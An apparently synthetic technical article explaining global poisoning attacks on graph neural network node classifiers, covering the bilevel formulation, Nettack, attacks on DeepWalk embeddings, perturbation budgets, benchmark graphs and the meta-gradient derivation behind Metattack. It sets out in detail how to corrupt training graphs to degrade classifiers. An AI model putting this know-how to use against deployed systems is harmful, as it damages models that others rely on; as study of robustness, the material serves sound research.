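# Global poisoning attacks on graph node classifiers: the bilevel problem and how it is solved

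## Node classification on graphs and what a poisoning attacker can change

A global poisoning attack on a graph node classifier changes the graph before training so that the trained classifier mislabels as many nodes as possible. The classifier is usually a graph neural network (GNN), which computes each node's output from the features of that node and its neighbours. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, presented what they describe as the first algorithm for such attacks. Earlier attacks on node classifiers targeted one chosen node at a time.

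Node classification is the task of predicting the class of every unlabelled node in a single graph where a few nodes are labelled. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, give as examples the role of a protein in an interaction network, the type of a customer in an online shop and the topic of a paper in a citation network. The citation network is the standard test case. Each of its $N$ nodes is a paper, and an edge joins two papers if one cites the other; researchers usually ignore the direction. The $N \times N$ adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever an edge joins two papers and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per paper, which typically records which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in it. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained on only 20 labelled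 papers per class, or 140 of the 2,708 papers in the Cora citation graph and 60 of the 19,717 in PubMed.

### One propagation step, before and after an edge flip

The model that Kipf and Welling introduced, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is the usual victim in this literature. One layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\hat{A} H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A+I)\tilde{D}^{-1/2}.$$

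Each row of $H^{(l)}$ is one node's representation, and $H^{(0)}$ is $X$. Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives every node an edge to itself, and $\tilde{D}$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees, including that extra edge. $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The common version has two layers and ends in a softmax, which turns scores into class probabilities. Training minimises the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class, summed over the labelled nodes only. Unlabelled nodes have no term in this sum, but their features and edges still affect it through $\hat{A}$.

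All of the graph's influence passes through the multiplication by $\hat{A}$. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, write it out node by node. If node $i$ has degree $d_i$ and representation $h_i$, its new value is

$$\bar{h}_i = \frac{1}{d_i+1}h_i + \sum_{j} \frac{a_{ij}}{\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}}h_j,$$

a weighted combination of its own value and its neighbours' values. Take four papers, a, b, c and d, with a single feature each: +1 for a and b, which belong to one class, and −1 for c and d, which belong to the other. The clean graph has the edges a–b and c–d. Every node has degree 1, so node a gets ½·1 + ½·1 = 1 and nothing moves. Now an attacker inserts the edge a–c. Node a has degree 2, and its new value is ⅓·1 + (1/√6)·1 + ⅓·(−1) ≈ 0.41.

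| Node | Own feature | One step, clean | One step, a–c inserted | Two steps, clean | Two steps, a–c inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | +1 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| b | +1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| c | −1 | −1.00 | −0.41 | −1.00 | −0.37 |
| d | −1 | −1.00 | −0.91 | −1.00 | −0.62 |

The features are unchanged and node b has the same edges as before, but its value also drops. In the first step, this is because a's higher degree shrinks the weight that b places on a. In the second step, c's −1 also reaches b through a. A flip can therefore affect nodes two hops away in a two-layer GCN. Every node in this example keeps its sign, so one flip does not change the predictions of a classifier that goes by the sign. Inserting a second edge, a–d, would bring a down to 0.03 after one step.

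The flip can also affect training, which the table does not show. If b is labelled, training fits the weights to 0.62 instead of 1.00, and those weights then classify every node in the graph, including nodes far from a and c.

Mixing in the neighbours is also why people use these models. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) gives an accuracy of 0.798 for a two-layer GCN and 0.559 for a two-layer network that ignores the edges. The gain depends on homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to share a class, and an attacker who inserts edges between nodes of different classes reduces that homophily.

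Attackers mostly compute with a simpler model. If one drops the ReLU between the two layers, the two weight matrices merge into one and the GCN becomes

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}(\hat{A}^2 X W).$$

Zügner and colleagues used this linearised GCN in 2018 to make their attack tractable. Wu and colleagues arrived at the same form a year later because they suspected that most of the GCN's benefit comes from local averaging, and they found accuracy comparable to the full GCN on many tasks. With $\hat{A}^2X$ computed in advance, training reduces to logistic regression, a convex problem, which makes it easier to reason about how changing the graph affects the trained model.

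### Why poisoning is the natural threat here

Kipf and Welling's set-up is transductive, meaning that the test nodes are already in the graph during training, with their features and edges but without their labels. In an inductive setting, the model is applied to new nodes after training. An evasion attack changes the data after training and leaves the model's weights as they are, while a poisoning attack changes the data before training and so affects the model trained on them. Zügner and colleagues argue that evasion is unrealistic for transductive node classification because the test data are part of the training data, so anyone who manipulates them also manipulates training.

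*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) proves this intuition with a simple construction. The defender trains on the clean graph, keeps a copy, and at test time uses the copy in place of whatever graph arrives. Accuracy on clean data is unchanged, and no evasion attack can change a prediction. Trained models can come close to this. On Cora, Gosch and colleagues combined adversarial training (training on graphs perturbed by an attack) with pseudo-labels, which a first model had predicted for the unlabelled nodes of the clean graph. A sufficiently flexible GNN then kept almost the same accuracy under severe perturbation, because it had memorised which features went with which pseudo-label. *EvA* (2025), a paper on evolutionary attacks, also warns that transductive evasion tests give a false sense of robustness.

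Memorising the graph does not protect against poisoning, because the victim only has the poisoned graph to memorise. Evasion attacks are still relevant to poisoning. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler et al., 2023) points out that evasion is the easier problem, because the weights stay fixed, and that an attacker can compute an evasion attack and give the resulting graph to a victim who trains on it. To attack the training directly, the attacker has to choose a graph while anticipating the weights that training on it will produce, which is an optimisation problem with a second one inside it.

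### The attacker's goal and knowledge

Nettack, the 2018 attack by Zügner and colleagues, tries to make a classifier put one chosen node in a wrong class. It can change the target's own edges and features, or it can act through other nodes that the attacker controls, which they call an influencer attack. A global attack, often called untargeted in the literature, tries to raise the misclassification rate over all test nodes, and any wrong class counts. All the test nodes share one budget of changes, so the attacker also has to choose which nodes to focus on.

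The attacker cannot compute that misclassification rate, because the labels of the test nodes are hidden. Zügner and Günnemann let the attacker see all features, all edges and the labels of the training nodes, but not the victim's architecture or weights. The attacker therefore trains a surrogate model, in their case the linearised GCN, optimises the graph against it, and relies on the changes also harming the model the victim trains. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) classes this as a gray-box attack because the attacker needs the training labels. This setting has remained the default, and *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) calls gray-box global poisoning the commonly used scenario and adds a white-box attack as a harder test.

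A white-box attacker also knows the model, including any defence built into it. In a poisoning attack, the attacker acts before the victim's final weights exist, so this extra knowledge is mainly of the architecture and training procedure. Few real attackers would have it, but Mujkanovic and colleagues assume it in order to measure robustness. A successful attack puts an upper bound on a model's robustness, and a stronger attack gives a tighter bound.

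Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, defend the gray-box assumption with the example of a citation network, where links, texts and research topics are all public through services such as Google Scholar, while a company may keep its classifier secret. The argument is fair for what an attacker can read but weaker for what an attacker can change. An author can add odd references to their own paper but cannot delete citations between two papers by other people. Nettack accounted for this by confining all changes to a set of nodes under the attacker's control. The global attack of 2019 may add or remove an edge between any two nodes in the graph, which makes it a better model of the worst case than of a particular spammer or fraudster.

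### Limits on the changes

An edge flip inserts an edge between two unconnected nodes or deletes an existing one. The budget $\Delta$ caps the number of flips, usually as a percentage of the edges in the clean graph. Papers write the cap as $\|\hat{A}-A\|_0 \le 2\Delta$, where $\hat{A}$ is now the changed adjacency matrix rather than the normalised one, and the left side counts the entries in which the two matrices differ. The factor of 2 appears because each undirected edge occupies two entries, and it is easy to overlook. Gosch and colleagues describe 798 changes as 5% of the edges of the Cora-ML graph, but 798 is 5% of its 15,962 nonzero entries, which corresponds to 399 edges.

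Zügner and Günnemann add two conditions meant to keep the attack unnoticed. No node may lose its last edge. And the degree distribution, the record of how many nodes have one edge, two edges and so on, may change only marginally. The check for this comes from Zügner and colleagues and is a likelihood-ratio test. It assumes that degrees follow a power law, $p(x) \propto x^{-\alpha}$, and estimates the exponent three times: for the clean graph, for the changed graph and for the two sets of degrees pooled. If $l$ denotes the log-likelihood of the degrees under the fitted law, the statistic is

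$$\Lambda = -2\,l(\text{pooled}) + 2\left[l(\text{clean}) + l(\text{changed})\right].$$

The attacker may make a flip only if $\Lambda$ stays below about 0.004. This threshold corresponds to a p-value of 0.95, so two samples drawn independently from the same power law would fail the test 95% of the time. The attacker still has room to make changes because the changed graph starts as a copy of the clean one, for which $\Lambda$ is exactly zero, and a few hundred flips among thousands of edges need not move it far. In a comparison on the Citeseer graph, Zügner and Günnemann found that enforcing the test did not significantly weaken their attack, and they concluded that attackers should always observe it. The result also suggests that the test is a weak safeguard, since it considers only how many edges nodes have, not which nodes those edges join.

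Gosch and colleagues object to limiting only the total number of changes. The average node in Cora-ML has 5.68 neighbours, so several hundred flips over the whole graph are enough to replace the entire neighbourhood of many nodes. They propose also capping the changes around each node. Mujkanovic and colleagues keep only the overall budget, in line with their aim of finding the strongest attack possible. Results from papers with different constraints are therefore not strictly comparable, even at the same percentage budget.

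An attacker can change node features and training labels as well as edges, though most work on global attacks concerns edges. Nettack alters both edges and features, Ma and colleagues rewrite the text from which a language model computes the features, and *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) gives the attacker separate budgets for flipping training labels and changing edges.

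### The standard graphs

Four datasets recur throughout. The sizes below are those of Zügner and Günnemann; the last two columns follow from them by arithmetic.

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes | Mean degree | Flips at a 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 2,879 | 7 | 5.7 | 399 |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,757 | 3,703 | 6 | 3.6 | 188 |
| PolBlogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | none | 2 | 27.4 | 836 |
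| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 500 | 3 | 4.5 | 2,216 |

Cora-ML, Citeseer and PubMed are citation networks, and PolBlogs is a network of links between political blogs from the time of the 2004 US election. Cora-ML is a different graph from the Cora used by Kipf and Welling, and their Citeseer has 3,327 nodes because it includes nodes outside the main connected component. Reported edge counts also depend on whether each edge is counted once or in both directions. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) lists 15,962 edges for Cora-ML, counting each in both directions, and 5,278 for Cora, counting each once.

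These are very small graphs. Zügner and Günnemann label 10% of the nodes and test on the rest, so one percentage point of accuracy on Cora-ML is about 25 papers. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) calls the graphs in earlier robustness studies "tiny" and notes that many authors treat PubMed as large. Memory limits the graph size, because an attack that considers every possible flip needs a gradient for every pair of nodes. PubMed's adjacency matrix has some 389 million entries, and Geisler and colleagues estimate that attacking it in this dense form takes around 20 GB. They ran global attacks on a graph of 2.5 million nodes by sampling a changing subset of the pairs, but those were evasion attacks, with the weights fixed. Zügner and Günnemann estimated that their own poisoning attack could handle at most roughly 20,000 nodes on a commodity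 graphics card, about the size of PubMed.

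## From poisoned datasets to poisoned graphs: the two-level problem, 2012–2019

Researchers had treated poisoning as a bilevel problem, meaning two nested optimisation problems, for several years before anyone applied the idea to graphs. The inner problem is the training run, which finds the weights that best fit a given dataset. The outer problem is the attacker's choice of dataset, and its objective depends on those weights. The early work dealt with independent examples that an attacker could move by small amounts, and with models that had a well-defined best fit. In a citation graph, the examples are linked and the attacker has to add or remove whole edges. A GNN trained on the graph also has no well-defined best fit.

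### Poisoned training points, 2012–2017

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, gave the attacker one extra training example. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes, labelled +1 and −1, with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible. The attacker fixes a wrong label for the extra example and chooses its features $x_c$ to maximise

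$$L(x_c) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max\left(0,\; 1 - y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\right).$$

Here $f_{x_c}$ is the SVM trained with the extra example, and the pairs $(x_k, y_k)$ are $m$ validation examples that the attacker holds. Each term is a hinge loss, which is positive when an example lies on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The attacker moves $x_c$ a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, retrains, and repeats until the gain becomes negligible. Finding that direction requires knowing how the trained SVM changes when $x_c$ moves, and Biggio and colleagues derived this from equations that every optimal SVM satisfies.

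They tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images per pair. In the runs they show, adding a single image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. When the starting image was a 7 mislabelled as a 1, the optimisation straightened its lower stroke until it looked more like a 1. The mislabelled image did more damage after this optimisation than before, so the wrong label alone does not explain the result. With so few training images, the effect varied a lot from run to run.

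Mei and Zhu (2015) stated the general problem in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*. The attacker chooses a dataset to minimise the sum of a risk, which measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants, and an effort, which measures how much the data changed. The constraint is that the model minimises the learner's own objective on that dataset.

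Their simplest example, which can be solved by hand, uses the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A least-squares line through the counts falls by about 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wants to hide this warming trend by altering the counts until the slope is zero. The slope is the sum of (year − 1950) × count over all years, divided by 85,850. The attacker can substitute this formula for the inner training problem, which leaves an ordinary optimization problem. The best attack depends on how effort is measured. If effort is the sum of squared changes, the best attack changes every year in proportion to its distance from 1950, by at most 5 days. If effort is the sum of absolute changes, the best attack alters a single year at one end of the record by about 172 days.

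SVMs and logistic regression have no formula for the best weights, so Mei and Zhu replaced training with its optimality conditions, the equations those weights satisfy. This works if the training problem is convex and the attacker can change the data continuously. They left discrete changes, such as flipping labels, to future work.

Neural networks do not meet the first requirement. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, separate the gradient of the attacker's loss into two parts:

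$$\frac{dL}{dx_c} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_c} + \left(\frac{\partial w}{\partial x_c}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

The first part is any direct effect of the poisoned point on the loss with the weights $w$ held fixed. The second is its effect through training, which is hard to compute because it includes the factor $\partial w/\partial x_c$, the change in the trained weights as the poisoned point changes. The standard method computes this factor from the optimality conditions. It takes memory proportional to the square of the number of weights and time proportional to the cube, and it requires training the model almost exactly to its optimum. Muñoz-González and colleagues instead stopped training after 60 to 200 steps and differentiated back through those steps, a technique known as unrolling.

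On a spam dataset with 100 training emails, poisoning 15% of the training data raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%, and that of a neural network with ten hidden neurons to as much as 25%. Poisoning points computed against one linear classifier damaged the other about as much and also noticeably damaged the network, but points computed against the network damaged the linear classifiers much less. This mildly supports the linear surrogates that graph attackers later used, although the models were tiny. According to Zügner and Günnemann, the method had little success on deep networks.

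### One target node and one embedding, 2018

In the 2018 paper on Nettack, Zügner and colleagues wrote the attack on a single node $v_0$ as a bilevel problem. The attacker maximises

$$\max_{c \neq c_{\text{old}}} \ln Z^*_{v_0,c} - \ln Z^*_{v_0,c_{\text{old}}},$$

where $Z^*$ contains the class probabilities from a model trained on the changed graph, and $c_{\text{old}}$ is the node's original class. The value is positive once some wrong class is more probable than the original one. They then solved an easier problem, because the optimality conditions offered no route on a discrete graph with so many weights. They trained the linearised GCN once on the clean graph, kept its weights fixed while choosing the changes, and trained the victim only after the graph was final. With $W$ fixed, $XW$ is a constant, and an edge flip affects the target's score only through one row of $\hat{A}^2$. They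 could therefore compute the exact new score for each candidate flip quickly, without any retraining.

When the attack used this shortcut and had a budget equal to the target's degree plus two, GCNs retrained on the changed Cora-ML graph classified 1% of the targets correctly, compared with 90% on the clean graph. They classified 67% correctly when the attacker could act only through five of the target's neighbours.

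A global attacker has far fewer changes per node than a targeted one. On a Cora-ML node of average degree, Nettack can make about eight changes, enough to replace the whole neighbourhood. A global attack at a 5% budget has 399 flips for 2,529 unlabelled nodes, or about one for every six nodes. It therefore needs flips that each harm many nodes, which is possible if they change the weights that all nodes share. An attack computed with fixed weights misses this effect. Nettack also proved too slow when Zügner and Günnemann tried to use it globally by picking a random target for each flip. It did not finish within three days on Cora-ML or PolBlogs.

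Another approach from 2018 used a formula to account for the effect of training. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, attacked DeepWalk, a method that learns a vector of $K$ numbers for each node from the graph's edges, without labels or features. DeepWalk samples random walks through the graph and gives similar vectors to nodes that occur close together in them. A separate classifier can then use these vectors, called embeddings. Training minimizes the embedding loss, and the attacker wants the loss that remains after training to be as high as possible.

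One cannot differentiate through randomly sampled walks, but earlier work had shown that, under certain assumptions, DeepWalk amounts to factorising a matrix computed directly from the graph. The best embedding then has the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \left( \sum_{p=K+1}^{N} \sigma_p^2 \right)^{1/2},$$

where $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the singular values of that matrix. The formula does not contain the embedding, so the attacker no longer has an inner problem to solve. Recomputing the singular values for every possible flip would still take too long. Bojchevski and Günnemann therefore estimate how flipping the pair $(i,j)$ shifts each eigenvalue $\lambda_y$ of the problem $Au = \lambda Du$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees:

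$$\Delta\lambda_y = \pm\left(2u_{yi}u_{yj} - \lambda_y(u_{yi}^2 + u_{yj}^2)\right).$$

The sign is plus for an insertion and minus for a deletion, and $u_{yi}$ is the entry for node $i$ in the $y$-th eigenvector. They score every deletion that leaves each node at least one edge, score a random sample of the possible insertions, and take the flips with the highest scores.

The solution is approximate because it estimates the eigenvalue shifts, replaces the singular values with a bound on them, and drops a logarithm from DeepWalk's matrix. The flips also affected models they were not designed for. On a 2019 conference poster, Bojchevski and Günnemann list a drop for GCNs that is less than a third of DeepWalk's at 250 flips and almost nine tenths of it at 500. A GCN trained with cross-entropy on labelled nodes has no comparable formula for its loss after training, so a direct attack on it had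 to handle the inner problem another way.

### The global problem in symbols

Zügner and Günnemann posed that problem for whole-graph accuracy in 2019. Write $A'$ for the changed adjacency matrix, to keep it apart from the normalised matrix $\hat{A}$. The features and the known labels stay fixed. The attacker solves

$$\max_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\left(A', \theta^*(A')\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(A') \in \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(A', \theta).$$

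The attacker chooses an admissible graph that maximises the attack loss after the weights have been trained to minimise the training loss on that same graph. $\Phi(A)$ is the set of admissible graphs, which must stay within the budget and meet the conditions on node degrees. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ is the usual cross-entropy on the labelled nodes, and $\theta$ is the set of all weights. Zügner and Günnemann write the outer problem as minimising the negative loss, which is equivalent.

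The changed graph enters the attack loss in two ways. It determines the weights, and it also determines the predictions that those weights produce, because a GNN multiplies by the adjacency matrix at prediction time too. In the SVM attack, by contrast, the validation examples stayed as they were and only the trained model changed. The derivative for a graph has the same two parts as the one Muñoz-González and colleagues used:

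$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{dA'} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A'} + \left(\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial A'}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial \theta}.$$

An attack with fixed weights uses only the first term. The second accounts for the damage done through training.

### Two substitutes for the hidden labels

The attacker would like $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ to be the number of misclassified test nodes. That number changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so attackers use a cross-entropy instead. Computing the cross-entropy requires the test labels, which are hidden, so Zügner and Günnemann tried two substitutes for them.

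One choice of attacker loss is the training loss itself, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$, in the variant called Meta-Train. The attacker then looks for a graph on which even the best fit to the known labels is poor, on the assumption that a model with a high training error will probably do badly on other nodes too. But a model can also fit its training nodes perfectly and still misclassify most of the test nodes. The training loss is low in that case, so it doesn't reflect the attack's success.

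This failure is a real possibility on Cora-ML, where the linearised GCN has 2,879 weights per class and only 281 labelled nodes to fit. If the 281 rows of $\hat{A}^2X$ for the labelled nodes are linearly independent, some choice of weights reproduces any set of labels, and scaling those weights up brings the cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero. If training were exact and had no penalty on large weights, every such graph would therefore have an attack loss of zero. The attack loss differs between these graphs only because training stops early, after 100 steps in Zügner and Günnemann's main experiments. The attacker is in effect looking for graphs on which the model learns the training labels slowly.

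The second substitute uses pseudo-labels from a model trained on the clean graph, in the variant Meta-Self. The attack loss is the cross-entropy on the unlabelled nodes, computed with these labels after retraining on the changed graph:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{self}} = -\sum_{v \in V_U} \ln Z_{v,\hat{c}_v}.$$

$V_U$ is the set of unlabelled nodes, $\hat{c}_v$ is the pseudo-label of node $v$, and $Z$ contains the predictions of the retrained model. The inner problem still trains only on the real labels. The outer loss is computed on the nodes the attacker cares about, and it can rise even when the model fits its training nodes perfectly.

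Pushing nodes away from their pseudo-labels fails where those labels are wrong, because it can move a node to its true class. The attacker may then use some of the budget to correct the victim's mistakes. In a graph with two classes, such as PolBlogs, moving a node out of the wrong class always puts it in the right one. If the attacker's model makes as many errors as a GCN on the clean graph, about 420 of the 2,529 pseudo-labels on Cora-ML are wrong, as are more than a quarter of those on Citeseer.

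Zügner and Günnemann also gave their attack the true test labels, to see how much worse it does without them. The table shows the percentage of unlabelled nodes that retrained GCNs misclassified.

| Attack loss | Cora-ML, 5% | Citeseer, 5% | PolBlogs, 5% | Cora-ML, 10% | Citeseer, 10% | PolBlogs, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| Training loss | 22.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 | 37.3 | 31.8 | 28.7 |
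| Pseudo-labels | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 | 34.5 | 38.6 | 26.1 |
| True test labels | 21.0 | 34.2 | 25.6 | 34.8 | 40.1 | 28.9 |

Neither substitute is always better. Pseudo-labels do more damage on all three graphs at 5%, but the training loss does more on Cora-ML at 10%. On PolBlogs at 10%, the difference is within the uncertainty, which is ±3.6 points for the training loss. Pseudo-labels have their clearest advantage on Citeseer, where they contain the most errors, so wrong pseudo-labels seem to matter less than one might expect.

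The row for the true labels is more surprising, because on Cora-ML at 5% an attacker who knows every label does 3.5 points worse than one who guesses them. If the attack solved the right problem exactly, knowing the labels could not make it worse. The main weakness there must therefore lie in the cross-entropy objective, the surrogate or the search for flips, rather than in the hidden labels.

### Which trained model?

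The formula refers to the weights that minimise the training loss, as if there were only one such set. Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that even a convex training problem may have several solutions, and that the attacker has to evaluate the outer objective at the one training finds. Mei and Zhu's formulation obscures this requirement because it minimises over the model as well as the data. Taken literally, it lets the attacker choose whichever loss-minimising model best suits the attack.

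The linearised GCN shows how much room this leaves. The gradient of its training loss is

$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} = M_L^{\top}(P_L - Y_L),$$

where $M_L$ contains the rows of $\hat{A}^2X$ for the labelled nodes, $P_L$ the predicted probabilities and $Y_L$ the correct labels written as zeros and ones. Suppose a word occurs in no paper within two steps of a labelled one. Its column in $M_L$ is zero, and so is the gradient for its weights. Without a penalty on large weights, they stay at their random starting values throughout training. Test papers that contain the word still use those weights. Two runs on the same graph can therefore reach the same training loss and disagree on test nodes. An edge flip that brings such a paper within two steps of a labelled one makes the weights trainable for the first time.

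A GCN with a ReLU has a non-convex training loss, so gradient descent from different starting points can also end in minima of different quality. Minima that differ only in the order of the hidden units give the same predictions, but others can give different ones, so a graph optimised against one training run may do less damage to another.

In practice, attackers replace the $\arg\min$ with the result of a specific training procedure. Zügner and Günnemann run a differentiable optimiser for a fixed number of steps, starting from new random weights before choosing each flip. To measure the damage, they train each victim ten times on every poisoned graph and repeat the attack for five splits into labelled and unlabelled nodes. Specifying the training procedure makes the problem well defined, but the solution then depends on training details such as the number of steps, which the attacker has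 to guess for the victim.

### Hardness and the size of the search

Mei and Zhu note that bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size. They are NP-hard even when both levels are linear, so the hardness does not depend on neural networks. To see why, suppose the outer variable is a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and the inner problem is to find the largest $t$ with $t \le x$ and $t \le 1-x$. The solution is the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$, which is zero only if $x$ is exactly 0 or 1. A large enough penalty on $t$ in the outer objective therefore forces $x$ to be 0 or 1. With many such variables, a linear bilevel problem can express any linear optimisation over zeros and ones, which is a standard NP-hard problem. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it does not show that any particular citation graph is hard to attack well.

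Some NP-hard poisoning problems allow good approximate solutions. In *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners*, Mei and Zhu (2015) identified a family with diminishing returns, where each change adds less the more changes the attacker has already made. For these problems, choosing the best single change at each step guarantees a good approximation. The number of misclassified nodes in a graph does not have this property, because a node may need two flips before its prediction changes, so the second flip adds more than the first.

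Exhaustive search is hopeless even on a small graph. Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes and therefore

$$\frac{2810 \times 2809}{2} = 3{,}946{,}645$$

pairs of nodes, each of which the attacker can flip. The number of ways to spend a 5% budget of 399 flips is

$$\binom{3{,}946{,}645}{399} \approx \frac{3{,}946{,}645^{399}}{399!} \approx \frac{10^{2631.9}}{10^{866.2}} \approx 10^{1766}.$$

Including attacks with fewer flips increases the number of possible graphs by only about 0.01%. The conditions on node degrees rule out some of these graphs, but far too few to make a search feasible. Choosing one flip at a time takes much less computation, but it is still too slow if the attacker retrains the model to test each candidate. At one second per training run, choosing the first flip would take 46 days, and choosing all 399 would take about 50 years.

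Attackers therefore need a way to score all pairs at once, and the usual one is a gradient. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, while an edge is either present or absent. The four-node example from earlier shows the difference. If the edge between a and c could have any weight $w$ from 0 to 1, node a's value after one propagation step would be

$$\bar{h}_a(w) = \frac{1-w}{2+w} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(2+w)}}.$$

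At $w=0$ the value is 1 and the slope is −0.875, so the gradient estimate of a's value after inserting the edge is 0.125. The actual value at $w=1$ is 0.41, so the estimated change has the right sign but overstates the drop by almost half. When Zügner and colleagues compared gradients with the actual changes in their surrogate's loss, the gradients were often inaccurate and sometimes had the wrong sign. They could avoid gradients for edge flips because, with one target and fixed weights, they could compute exact scores quickly. A global attacker who also wants to account for training has no exact score that is fast enough to compute for four million pairs.

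## Differentiating through training: the meta-gradient attack of 2019

Zügner and Günnemann score all four million node pairs of Cora-ML from a single training run. The attacker trains the linearised GCN for a fixed number of steps, computes how a small change in each entry of the adjacency matrix would affect the attack loss at the end of training, and adds or removes the edge whose change appears most harmful. The attacker then retrains the model from scratch on the changed graph. Most later papers call this attack Metattack.

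### The graph as a hyperparameter

A hyperparameter is a quantity that a practitioner fixes before training, such as the learning rate. People often tune hyperparameters by trial and error, but because gradient descent is a sequence of differentiable steps, they can also differentiate the final loss with respect to a hyperparameter and adjust the hyperparameter to reduce that loss. This technique belongs to meta-learning, the study of how to improve the learning process itself. Zügner and Günnemann treat the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter and adjust it to increase the classifier's loss after training.

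An entry of the matrix can only be 0 or 1, so strictly speaking it has no derivative. The attacker computes one anyway by pretending that an edge can have any weight in between. Suppose the surrogate trains by plain gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$, starting from random weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(A', \theta_t).$$

After $T$ steps, the attacker uses $\theta_T$ in place of the exact minimiser $\theta^*$. Every step uses the graph, so $\theta_T$ is a function of $A'$, and the chain rule gives the meta-gradient:

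$$\nabla^{\text{meta}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A'} + J_T^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial \theta_T}, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial \theta_t}{\partial A'}.$$

This is the derivative of the exact problem with $\theta_T$ in place of $\theta^*$. It again has a direct term, for the edge's effect on the predictions, and a training term, for its effect through the weights. Unrolling the $T$ training steps makes the training term computable.

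### Where the second derivatives enter

To find $J_T$, one differentiates the update rule. The training gradient depends on the graph in two ways, because $A'$ appears in the loss and has also shaped the current weights. Both contribute:

$$J_{t+1} = (I - \alpha H_t)\,J_t - \alpha C_t, \qquad J_0 = 0.$$

The Hessian $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to pairs of weights, and $C_t$ contains the mixed second derivatives with respect to one weight and one entry of the graph. In each step, the $C_t$ term adds the edge's immediate effect on the update, and the factor $I - \alpha H_t$ carries forward the effect accumulated over earlier steps.

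The linearised GCN makes $C_t$ easy to interpret. Its training gradient, $M_L^\top(P_L - Y_L)$, multiplies the propagated features of the labelled nodes by the model's errors on them. Differentiating with respect to one entry $a_{uv}$ gives

$$\left(\frac{\partial M_L}{\partial a_{uv}}\right)^{\!\top}(P_L - Y_L) + M_L^\top\,\frac{\partial P_L}{\partial a_{uv}}.$$

The left part is the change in the features that the model learns from, weighted by its current errors. The right part is the change in those errors. Both are zero if $u$ and $v$ are more than two steps away from every labelled node, because $M_L$ then stays the same. Inserting an edge between two such nodes can change predictions but not the weights, so its meta-gradient is just the direct term. Pairs near labelled nodes also have the training term, and several later attacks try to correct the resulting bias towards these pairs.

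Computing $J_T$ itself is out of the question. On Cora-ML the surrogate has 2,879 × 7 = 20,153 weights and the adjacency matrix has 7.9 million entries, so $J_T$ would contain about 159 billion numbers, or some 640 GB in single precision. The attacker only needs the product of $J_T^\top$ with one vector, though, and can build it up by going through the training run backwards. One starts with

$$p_T = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial \theta_T}, \qquad g_T = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A'}$$

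and then computes, for $t = T-1, \dots, 0$,

$$g_t = g_{t+1} - \alpha C_t^\top p_{t+1}, \qquad p_t = (I - \alpha H_t)\,p_{t+1}.$$

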